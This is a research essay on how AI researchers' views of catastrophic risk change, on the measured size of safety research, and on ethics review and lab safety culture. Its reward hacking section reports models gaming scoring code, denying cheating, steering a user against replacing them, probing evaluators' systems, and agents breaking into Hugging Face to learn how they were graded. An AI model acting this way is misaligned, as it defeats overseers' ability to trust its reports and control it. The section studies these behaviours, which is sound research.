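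Better evidence would come from asking the same people the same questions before and after July, which neither AI Impacts nor the Cybernews poll has done. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of US national security professionals, closed before the incidents, in which 40 per cent saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. The report's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was sure that the incidents would have influenced the results. She could find out by sending the same respondents the questionnaire again. AI Impacts could do the same with its sample, and ask people which event, if any, had changed their minds.

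### Who remained unmoved

Some security experts saw nothing fundamentally new in the incidents. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, told Hall that those so far had "generally been security incidents". He did not claim to know the future. He thought alignment looked much harder than security, and saw this as a reason to begin with security, where people know what to do. Yann LeCun went much further than Dinaburg, blaming badly designed sandboxes and remaining entirely unworried.

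Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, doubts that existing defences are enough. Engineers designed them to stop human attackers, who have to sleep, and she expects that thousands of capable agents working together would eventually find a way through. Dinaburg's advice could still be the best available for the next year, because better isolation limits damage whatever the agents are trying to do.

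Critics quoted in MK's report call the extinction warnings unscientific because nobody can test or falsify them. This complaint is fair when a warning gives only a percentage, but less convincing against narrower claims. For example, Kokotajlo expected agents to report one another, and the July attack contradicted that.

President Donald Trump agreed with China in September to share information on AI dangers, but he still thought fears about AI were overblown. Condon reports him saying that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" while it led China. His stated reason was what the country would lose by slowing down, so another incident might not change his mind unless it also changed his view of the race with China.

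Other people were deeply worried but kept their jobs. In interviews published by the non-profit Palisade Research and described by SMARTmania, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that absurdly high. He said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance at about one half. He thinks companies exaggerate how much they need one another's agreement to stop, and that any of them could stop on its own.

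## Do readings, conversations and vivid examples change researchers' minds?

People who worry about AI can't control when an incident like the attack on Hugging Face happens, but they can send colleagues articles or raise the subject in conversation. They have done both for years, and a few have measured the results. Those few mostly recorded what people said they believed, sometimes only minutes afterwards, and seldom checked what anyone worked on later.

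### Ninety-seven conversations in 2022

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates picked 92 from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. About two-thirds worked in universities, and 38 were doctoral students. The invitation offered money and did not mention AI safety. Even so, Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5 per cent of those invited agreed, and thought this had favoured sociable people with spare time.

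Gates first asked the researchers what excited and worried them about AI, and whether AI systems would ever be able to do every human job. Gates then presented two arguments. The first concerned an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Engineers struggle to turn such wishes into mathematics, so a highly intelligent system may fail to do exactly what its designers intended, which could be dangerous. The second, a version of instrumental convergence, was that such a system would have an incentive to stop people from switching it off.

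Of the 95 researchers who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation, including some who also raised objections. A common objection was that engineers would solve the problem during normal development or catch it in testing. Others replied that humans have alignment problems too, that AI need not be perfectly aligned, or that nobody would give a system such a badly chosen goal. Many thought human oversight would deal with the problem raised by the second argument. Seventeen people were more concerned about the misuse of AI, and eleven thought other large risks to humanity were more dangerous.

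Only 41 per cent of the researchers Gates interviewed had heard of AI alignment, though 76 per cent had heard of AI safety. Thirty people had never heard of alignment but accepted the argument for it once Gates explained it, so their earlier silence on the subject didn't mean they had considered and rejected it. They may have agreed partly out of politeness, since Gates was paying them for the interview.

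### Changed beliefs and changed work

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and got 82 replies, an unusually high rate. Asked "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?", 51 per cent answered yes, and 15 per cent said it had caused them to take new actions in their work. If both percentages refer to everyone who replied, about 42 people reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and about 12 reported new actions.

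Neither answer shows much about what changed. A researcher who found the arguments weaker than she had expected could truthfully report a lasting effect, and a "new action" might be a new research project or one extra paper on a reading list. The study also had no comparison group, so some of these people might have changed their minds anyway. Still, these 82 researchers are a far better sample of the technical community than most persuasion studies have, and half of them thought an hour's conversation had mattered.

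In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates looked for signs that an interview would have a lasting effect on a researcher. Neither researchers' initial sympathy for the arguments nor their forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive predicted this. The best predictor was whether they said during the interview that they had changed their mind about something. Of the 58 people who answered that question, 24 said yes, and they were more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49). Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated, so the true share who changed their mind was probably lower.

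Stated interest in alignment work was a poorer guide to who later acted. Of the 55 researchers who gave an answer on the subject, 13 said they might work on alignment, but none of the 13 later reported new actions. These numbers are too small to show that interest and action are unrelated. If 12 of the 82 people who replied took action, and all 13 interested researchers were among the 82, there would be no overlap by chance about one time in nine.

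Almost all of the thirteen researchers added conditions. They would need to learn more, or they wanted a specific research question or some incentive. Researchers generally wanted projects close to their existing skills, and some of those who declined asked for examples of the problem in current systems. Such examples are easier to find in 2026. A conversation that ends with agreement but no project may therefore change a researcher's opinion without changing what she works on.

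### The texts that researchers preferred

Gates and Collin Burns also ran a small pilot, described in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, in which they asked randomly chosen authors from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2021 to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. About 28 people rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table gives the combined ranking.

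| Place | Author and title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" | Ways of thinking about future AI systems |
| 2 | Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | What machine-learning researchers think about AI risk |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | An appeal to researchers who work on language |
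| 4 | John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | Common misconceptions |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | A short statement of the alignment problem |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" | Directions for research |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | How trained models could acquire the wrong goals |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | The argument for an existential risk |

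The researchers preferred technical pieces by people who worked in machine learning. In their comments they asked for experimental evidence and disliked philosophical arguments, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Gates and Burns noted that the talks and essays by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith were popular among effective altruists. The text that convinced one person may therefore be a poor choice to recommend to a colleague in machine learning.

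The ranking is rough because the same people read all eight texts in a fixed sequence, with Russell and Bowman near the start and Schulman at the end, so boredom or earlier arguments could have affected later scores. The authors' reputations may also have mattered as much as their style. One reader of the results suggested separating the two by showing the same essay under different names.

A more serious worry is that researchers may have preferred the texts that made the most modest claims. Steinhardt's essays, which they rated highest, mainly argue that AI systems can change qualitatively as they grow. The essays barely mention alignment and do not claim that AI could cause extinction, so a researcher could agree with all of them and see no reason to do anything differently. The texts by Cotra and Carlsmith discuss catastrophe most directly, and researchers rated them lowest.

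Gates's own talk is a partial exception. It came second even though it dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout, perhaps because it began with the opinions of the audience's own colleagues and answered their objections. The participants probably knew that Gates helped run the survey, but they criticised the talk freely.

Unlike the interviews and the pilot, Field's study compared people who had encountered an argument with people who hadn't, by randomly assigning four readings. Russell's essay was the best received of the three warnings Field used, but none of them had a detectable effect on readers' concern.

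Starting with the mildest text may still make sense, because a reader who becomes curious may work out the more alarming implications herself. But these ratings don't measure whether a text is true. A company that wanted to reassure its engineers could use the same method to find the most agreeable reasons not to worry.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, four months before the attack on Hugging Face, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about his and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued for about 13 minutes that AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put objections to him for 35 minutes, including that language models learn from human writing and so might be easier to align than other kinds of AI. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

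*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares matching surveys that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees completed before and after the event. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent.

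"From 50 to 70 per cent" overstates the change, because people could only choose between wide ranges. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 gave the same answer. How far people moved depended on how much they already knew about the subject.

| Previous familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
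|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had no previous familiarity. The "experts" were self-described, and only two of the ten changed their answer, so these results don't show that expertise makes people less worried. People who already know the arguments may have nothing new to react to.

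These people had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed with the same statement. The audience's starting estimate of 50 per cent was ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023, although the questions differed slightly. Only eight of the 89 were academics in any field, and the audience survey did not identify people who worked on AI.

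Self-selection limits whom the result applies to but does not explain why answers changed over the evening, though other weaknesses might. People who have just heard a persuasive speaker may feel that a higher number is expected of them, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people completed the first survey but not the second. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the rest would look more persuaded than the whole audience was. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the study, and they did not survey anyone again a month later.

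### Writing oneself into a disaster

Attempts to make climate change feel closer have had almost no average effect on action. Most gave everyone similar material. In *The As-If Machine* (October 2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues tried a more personal method. Participants described their lives on a form, and an AI program used the answers to write the opening of a story in which a policy problem disrupted their day. They then continued the story for six or seven minutes. When they paused, the program offered a few more words, which they could accept or ignore.

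The first experiment had 1,007 participants and was about cuts to science funding, which had left the writer waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist. The second had 894 participants and was about a cyberattack on satellites. Both recruited adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Neither tested a technical audience or asked about AI risk. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the personalised story, to an expert-written story on the same issue, or to writing with the same program about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

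The table gives the differences between the personalised story and each alternative, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with the expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding feels close | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Support for science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| A satellite attack feels close | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support for satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |
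| Intention to vote or speak out against cuts to it | 0.41 | 0.56 |

A difference of 0.36 is modest. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person who had written herself into the story would feel closer to the issue than a random person from the other group about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ.

The stories reliably changed feelings, but their effect on opinions depended on the subject. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest this is because people already had firm views on science funding but had hardly thought about satellites. The last row is the closest the study came to measuring action, but it records only intentions, which people stated immediately after writing. They could say they would vote against a candidate without having to act on it until election day.

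In both experiments, the estimated effects were larger among people who knew less about the issue. Among those more familiar with science funding, the effect on support was close to zero. Together with the pattern at Harvard, this suggests that vivid scenarios would have less effect on AI researchers than on the public, at least for researchers who have already heard the arguments. Such researchers are probably more common now than in 2022, so a first conversation about alignment may have less effect than Gates's did.

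Vividness also has drawbacks. In the satellite experiment, 37 per cent of substantive complaints were that the story was implausible, and one participant found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Other participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. The researchers acknowledge that the program could make an invented risk feel just as close as a real one. Writing about an AI takeover may raise an engineer's concern by showing her how one might feel, but it gives her no evidence that one will happen.

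### A newer trial with practitioners

The best recent evidence from a technical audience concerns near-term harm. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how to reach "non-champions", people who build AI systems but have no particular interest in responsible AI. They first observed about 22 hours of meetings at a technology organisation. One data scientist filled in the parts of a template that helped with her immediate task and skipped the section on fairness. A developer said she would use the organisation's assessment forms only if someone made her.

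The team then used AI to write what it called "sticky stories", which were meant to be concrete, severe, surprising, diverse and relevant to the reader's product. In one, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. Only one employee, David, uses the accessibility lift, so the system keeps postponing its maintenance until the lift traps him for hours during a shareholder meeting. An engineer who has read many headlines about biased hiring software may never have considered that her maintenance model could discriminate because few people use a lift.

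The trial had 29 participants, all practitioners and most of them non-champions. Those who read the sticky stories spent about ten times as long looking for possible harms as those who read ordinary AI-written ones. They also identified five times as many new categories of harm and reflected on them more critically. Both groups read stories, so the difference must come from the kind of story or from chance differences between two small groups.

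A longer list of harms isn't necessarily better, because Nahar and colleagues deliberately chose severe and surprising events, and people may overestimate the probability of such events after a vivid description. The exercise is most useful if the engineer then checks which of the harms her system could really cause. She can do this for a lift by looking at the repair records, but she has no such records for permanent loss of control over AI, so the same method might leave her with a stronger impression and no way to test it.

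Real incidents avoid part of this problem because somebody has already investigated them. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cites a study by Feffer and colleagues, who used a public database of AI incidents in an undergraduate machine-learning course. Using the database improved students' understanding of AI harms and made the harms seem more urgent to them. This change could matter more in undergraduates than in senior engineers because undergraduates have yet to choose their careers, but the urgency they feel at the end of a course may not affect which jobs they take.

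### The trial nobody has run

None of these studies randomly assigned AI researchers to receive either an argument about catastrophic risk or something else, and later checked both groups' work. A fairly conventional trial could do this. It could recruit authors from recent conferences with an invitation that, like Gates's, did not mention safety. Half would have a 50-minute conversation about catastrophic risk with an experienced machine-learning researcher. The rest would have an equally long conversation about another neglected subject, such as why so many published results are hard to reproduce.

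A year later, assessors would examine each participant's papers, public code and job changes without knowing which conversation that person had. They would also offer everyone the same ten hours of paid safety work and count who finished it rather than who accepted, since accepting is easier. People who stopped replying would stay in the analysis, because public records would still show much of what they had done.

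The trial would need many more people than Gates interviewed. If 5 per cent of researchers would take up some safety work anyway and the conversation raised this to 10 per cent, the trial would need about 435 people in each group, or 870 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. If 5 per cent of those invited accepted, the organisers would have to send 17,400 invitations, fewer than AI Impacts sent for its December 2024 survey. The 435 conversations about risk would take around 360 hours, or roughly nine weeks of full-time work for one person.

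Researchers in the comparison group might hear the argument from colleagues in the other group. Assigning entire laboratories to one conversation or the other would reduce this problem but require more participants. A third group could have the conversation about risk and also receive a short list of projects suited to their skills. If only that group changed its work, the obstacle would be a shortage of suitable projects rather than a lack of concern.

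A fourth group should hear the best case that catastrophic risk is overstated. Without this group, the organisers could not tell whether people were responding to the argument or to an hour of flattering attention from an expert. The organisers should also ask all participants to explain the strongest objection to their own view. The trial has not necessarily failed if a researcher does this well and still decides to work on something else.

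## Can distant risks be made part of ordinary research work?

Readings and conversations are meant to change what researchers believe. Changing the work itself can lead researchers with no strong view about catastrophe to do something useful about it anyway. People have tried this by restating distant worries as technical problems that researchers can study now, and by requiring authors and grant applicants to consider the consequences of their work.

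### A cleaning robot instead of a superintelligence

By 2016, much of the public discussion of AI accidents concerned superintelligence. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued that people could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, which could lead to imprecise speculation. The researchers, who came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, illustrated five research problems by asking what could go wrong with a robot that cleans offices.

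| Problem | How the robot could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | It disables its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | It can't ask about every object, so it throws away somebody's phone |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | It uses methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

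Amodei and colleagues described these problems in the ordinary terms of machine learning and proposed experiments, some of them small enough for a doctoral student. None of the problems requires a robot cleverer than people. One experiment was to train a program to move a block through a room full of vases and see whether it could learn to avoid them without being explicitly told to. A year earlier, Andrew Ng had said that it was not yet productive to work on evil machines, but the paper listed work that researchers could start immediately, however likely or unlikely they thought a catastrophe was.

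### Reward hacking, from thought example to measurement

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to earn more of a reward, a number meant to represent what its designers want. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way they did not intend. Suppose the robot gets a point for each mess it can no longer see. It can earn ten points by cleaning up ten messes in 50 minutes, or by covering its camera in one minute. If training favours points per minute, the robot will learn to cover the camera. Wiener's bottle factory had a similar fault.

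Amodei and colleagues admitted that reward hacking might not occur in the fairly simple systems of 2016, or that engineers could correct it without much harm. They expected it to become more common as agents grew more complex. Many of the early cases were comic. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) retells several, including a boat in a racing game that drove in circles to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, published the survey. The institute is not neutral, but the survey includes results that don't support its case.

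By 2025 general-purpose models were doing the same thing. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. The models disavowed cheating when METR asked about it, so they had apparently not misunderstood what users wanted. In one METR test that Rogero reproduces, a model hacked in 80 per cent of runs. The rate stayed at 80 per cent when METR added "Please do not cheat" to the prompt, and rose to 95 per cent when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer probably intended. The rise may be due to chance, since every result is a multiple of five, which suggests that METR did few runs, but neither request solved the problem.

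Later researchers measured reward hacking more systematically. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. In one, a model has to complete a set of written tasks, but the file for one of them is empty. The model has information showing that a program will check only whether every task has an answer in the right format. Inventing an answer without mentioning that the task is missing counts as hacking.

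Another setting uses a comparison to rule out innocent explanations. A model that sorts a user's emails reads a message in which a colleague recommends replacing the user's email assistant, which is the model itself. In the control version, the colleague recommends replacing a different assistant. The researchers measured only how much more often the model told the user to ignore the first message than the second.

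All the leading models tested, mostly from 2025, hacked at least sometimes in most of the settings. The team also compared four pairs of models in which the second had received extra reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. This training raised the rate of hacking by 32 to 170 per cent. On average, the rate roughly quadrupled in coding tasks and rose by 43 per cent in the others. Some of the increase may reflect ability rather than inclination, because the weaker models sometimes made too little progress to have a chance to hack.

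Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked, including some released in 2026, sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut that breaks the rules or goes beyond the scope of the task, whether or not the model intends to deceive. When staff accidentally gave one model an impossible task, it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. When asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

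It is less clear that more capable models cheat more often. AISI found no clear trend, and Rogero lists studies with conflicting results. More capable models do seem to cheat in more elaborate ways. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them, a far more elaborate method than covering a robot's camera.

These measurements should change the mind of anyone who thought AI systems would do what people meant. They provide much less evidence about the risk of extinction. When a model invents a summary to pass a test, researchers learn that it will pursue a score against its users' wishes, but not whether it would resist being switched off or could succeed if it tried.

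### Producing the feared behaviour on purpose

Some researchers try to study the missing steps by creating a small, controlled example of the behaviour they fear, called a "model organism" after the mice and flies that biologists use to study disease. A team might train a model in a way that gives it a suspected fault, then observe how the fault develops and which treatments remove it.

Anthropic used this approach in 2025 to investigate whether reward hacking leads to anything worse. According to Rogero, models that had learned to hack their training tasks also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable worked better. The other bad behaviour then spread less, perhaps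 because the model was no longer learning to disobey. The researchers don't fully understand why this works, and others have found gaps in it.

A demonstration like this shows that something can happen, but not how often it will. A biologist who gives a mouse a tumour learns how tumours grow, but not how many wild mice have them. Researchers may also publish only the set-ups that worked. If a team tries 20 set-ups, each with a 5 per cent chance of producing an alarming result by luck, it will get at least one such result 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^20). Readers therefore need to know how many set-ups the team tried, and how an otherwise identical model behaved without the special training.

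With those safeguards, a demonstration could give an engineer who thinks loss of control is improbable the kind of evidence she needs.

### How much safety research is there?

Counts of safety research differ mainly because their definitions of it differ. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports a Georgetown University count that covered ethics as well as safety. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) counted papers on "responsible AI", a category that includes privacy, fairness and transparency in the institute's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The most useful recent count is *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its team had a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. Another LessWrong post, *AI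 safety field growth analysis 2025*, counted people rather than papers.

| Count | What it treats as safety | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Georgetown, 2017–2022 | Safety and ethics, in all AI papers | About 2% |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 | Responsible AI, at leading conferences | 1,278 papers, up from 992 in 2023 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, 2026 | Misalignment and the safety of advanced AI, but not fairness or factual errors | 999 papers, or 8.3% |
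| *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* | Full-time work at safety organisations and teams | About 600 technical and 500 other staff |

The 8.3 per cent does not yet include NeurIPS 2026. In 2019 the share was 0.3 per cent, or nine papers.

Few of these papers deal directly with loss of control. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 28 per cent are on interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Only 48 papers, or 2 per cent, fall under scheming and deception, control or model organisms. Much of the work on these topics appears in workshops, preprints and blog posts, which the count excludes, and some of the papers on oversight or monitoring are relevant. Even so, the share of machine-learning research aimed at preventing catastrophe is far smaller than 8.3 per cent.

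The headcount is rougher. Its staff figures for about 70 technical organisations are intuitive guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. One reader noticed that an organisation was listed twice. Another pointed out that revisions had consistently raised the earlier figures, and suspected that the current one was 50 to 100 per cent too low. The post estimates that technical staff have grown by 21 per cent a year, but it assumes that each organisation has always been its present size. For example, it counts Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from the company's founding in 2010. This assumption overstates the field's early size and understates its later growth.

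Six hundred people would be about 0.4 per cent of the 165,226 authors from whom the UCL team drew its sample, and even twice that number would be less than 1 per cent. Many of those authors probably do little AI research, so safety's true share of working time may be higher. Safety's share of papers is also much larger than its share of people, because the headcount leaves out most people who write safety papers, such as a professor who publishes one a year among several on other subjects.

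Training fellowships are harder to measure. The mentoring programme MATS led 48 of the conference papers, more than any other organisation the LessWrong team tracked, but only about 2 per cent of the total. Applications to MATS have risen steeply, but they show how many people want to enter the field, which may be very different from how many the programme can train.

### Did the agenda, the money or the models cause the growth?

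*Concrete Problems* did not produce quick growth in safety papers at conferences. Three years after it appeared, only nine of 2,701 accepted papers were about safety. The share was still 1.5 per cent in 2023, then jumped to 4.2 per cent in 2024. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and a project often takes about a year to become a conference paper. The timing suggests that capable language models mattered more than the agenda, because they gave researchers real systems to test. But public warnings about extinction also became more prominent in 2023, so timing alone can't separate their effect from that of the models.

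Most of the growth in safety papers came from work with no known link to a safety organisation or funder. In 2019 five of the nine safety papers had a link to one that the LessWrong team tracked. In 2026 this was true of 150 of the 954 whose full text the team could retrieve. Linked papers made up only about 15 per cent of the increase. The team thinks it missed about a tenth of such links, too few to change this share much. Early grants may still have contributed indirectly, for example by paying for methods and datasets that unfunded researchers later used.

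The agenda probably influenced what researchers did once they had suitable models. "Scalable oversight", one of the five problems from 2016, is now a category with 164 conference papers. When language models began to cheat on tests, researchers already had a name for the behaviour and ten possible remedies. One was to plant a weakness as a "trip wire" and see whether the system exploited it, which is close to what Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* proposes a citation study, which could show how much of the newer work builds on the agenda.

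### A paragraph on consequences

In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to include a statement of their work's "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", both positive and negative. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors whose work was very theoretical could write that it did not apply to them. The rules on rejection were confusing. According to one page, reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but according to another, they could reject a paper on ethical grounds.

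*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examined the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words. About 10 per cent of all papers and 25 per cent of theory papers opted out, and the shortest statements consisted only of "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Authors generally wrote more about benefits than harms, though the study measured this crudely, by counting positive and negative words.

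Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a random sample of 300 statements and sorted their contents into themes. Efficiency came up in 30 per cent of them, bias in 24 per cent, privacy in 19 per cent and jobs in 6 per cent. No theme covered catastrophic risk or loss of control. A stray mention could have been placed under another theme, but the subject was evidently rare. Only 31 of the 300 statements mentioned when the consequences might occur, and these rarely did more than distinguish immediate effects from later ones.

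In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that asked, among other things, whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Its organisers said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Any discussion of these effects now counted towards the page limit. Authors got an extra page but could fill it with other material, so discussing harms took space they could have used for another experiment.

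In a survey of 50 researchers that both studies cite, most had spent less than two hours on their statements. At two hours each, the statements for all the accepted papers would have taken about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of one person's full-time work. Sixteen per cent of respondents had sought outside help, so a few took the task seriously. Nobody knows whether writing a statement led any of them to choose a different project, since most had finished the research by then.

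### What happens after an ethics flag

Conferences also let reviewers flag a paper for ethical concerns. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) checked whether these flags changed the research, using ICLR because it publishes reviews even for rejected papers. The team found 2,498 flagged submissions, rising from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn, they could trace 446 to a later public version.

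Of these papers, 217 had no visible change in response to the concern. Another 153 had mainly changed how they described or discussed it. Only 76, or 17 per cent, had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing details that identified people or by adding a safety evaluation. When the researchers read 25 review histories closely, they found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. One author told them that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers".

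This study is the best evidence that ethics review can become a formality, but it doesn't show that authors ignored 83 per cent of valid concerns. Some flags were probably mistaken, and in six of the 25 papers the authors had already taken suitable precautions. The study also could not count authors who gave up a project because of a flag. It covered rejected and withdrawn papers, over which the original reviewers no longer had any power. Reviewers can demand more of a paper the conference wants to accept, and in 2021 NeurIPS accepted several papers only on the condition that they met ethical requirements.

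Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, so that a rejection doesn't erase the flags from the record. They also want some review before researchers collect data and run experiments.

### Review before the money arrives

Stanford had already tried early review. Its Ethics and Society Review, described in *ESR* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), covered 41 proposals to a university AI funding programme in its first year. Applicants described the risks their project might pose to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of academics from across campus read these statements, commented, and sometimes asked for further changes. Researchers could receive their grants only after completing the process.

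This gave them a reason to answer carefully while they could still change the design. Ordinary grant applications often discourage such care. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) observe in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that funders tend to ask about public benefit, so an applicant gains little by pointing out possible harm.

Of the researchers who gave feedback on the Stanford process, 58 per cent said it had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The 58 per cent is not directly comparable with the much lower 17 per cent in the ICLR study, because Nishi and colleagues compared documents, while the Stanford researchers were reporting on their own work to a programme at their university that might fund them again. The influence they reported could also have been quite small. A stronger test would compare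 each original proposal with what the team did two years later.

The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, dual use (research that could be used for harm as well as good), and unrepresentative data. Concerns about dual use could include a catastrophe, such as an engineered virus. Loss of control was not among the most common concerns.

### Which approach reaches catastrophic risk?

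Authors who have to describe the consequences of their work mostly describe familiar harms. This isn't surprising, because a single paper rarely changes the chance of a catastrophe by much. A student who finds a way to train models 2 per cent faster can fairly say that she foresees no effect on human survival. A thousand researchers with similar results can say the same, even if their combined work brings dangerous systems several years closer. To identify that combined effect, a conference or funder would have to assess whole areas of research rather than question each author separately.

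Restating the risk as a technical problem applies more widely, since reward hacking turned out to be involved in a real attack. It also doesn't depend on what researchers believe about extinction. An engineer may work on reward hacking simply because customers dislike an agent that fakes its results. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to fund some of this research, although they might have funded it for that reason without any safety agenda.

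The disadvantage is that researchers may study something easier under the name of the original worry. Adversarial robustness, which includes work on images altered to fool a classifier, was the largest category of safety papers from 2020 to 2022. Such research can matter for safety, but a team could do it without considering advanced AI. A count of safety papers based on titles and abstracts is especially easy to inflate, because researchers can add a sentence about safety without changing an experiment. One check is to delete that sentence and see whether the results would still help anyone decide if an AI system is safe to use.

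A narrow technical problem can also leave out much of what goes wrong in practice. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the 2016 problems with real cases and argued that accidents depend on social conditions as well as a designer's mistakes. The hypothetical cleaning robot in a paper has one designer with one intention, whereas many people share responsibility for an AI agent that a company uses.

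A funder could combine the two approaches by asking for a measurement instead of a paragraph. A team seeking money to train an agent would have to report how often the agent exploited a flawed test before and after training, much as AI companies' frontier safety frameworks require certain tests of new models. Reviewers could check this number, unlike a forecast about society, and the team would still have it if it resubmitted the work elsewhere. But teams that chose their own tests would soon learn to pick ones their agents passed, which would itself be a form of reward hacking.

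## How have other research organisations built a safety culture?

Conferences and funders can ask researchers about risk, but they are not present when someone decides to skip a precaution. American chemistry departments, NASA and hospitals have all tried to change how people behave at that moment. Hospitals have the best evidence on whether it worked, because surgical complications are common enough for researchers to measure changes in their rate.

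### The fire at UCLA

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was transferring tert-butyllithium, a chemical that ignites in air. It spilled onto her hands, arms and torso and caught fire, according to UC San Diego's *UC Regents Laboratory Safety Settlement for the Department of Chemistry-Biochemistry*. She was not wearing a lab coat, and she died 18 days later. A colleague had tried to smother the flames with his coat but did not think of the emergency shower a few feet away, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Tragic lab accident kills young worker* (2012).

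Two months before the fatal fire, UCLA's own inspectors had found people in the same laboratory working without lab coats. The Los Angeles Times' *State fines UCLA in fatal lab fire* reports that California's workplace regulator fined the university more than $31,000 and cited it for failing to address the inspectors' findings.

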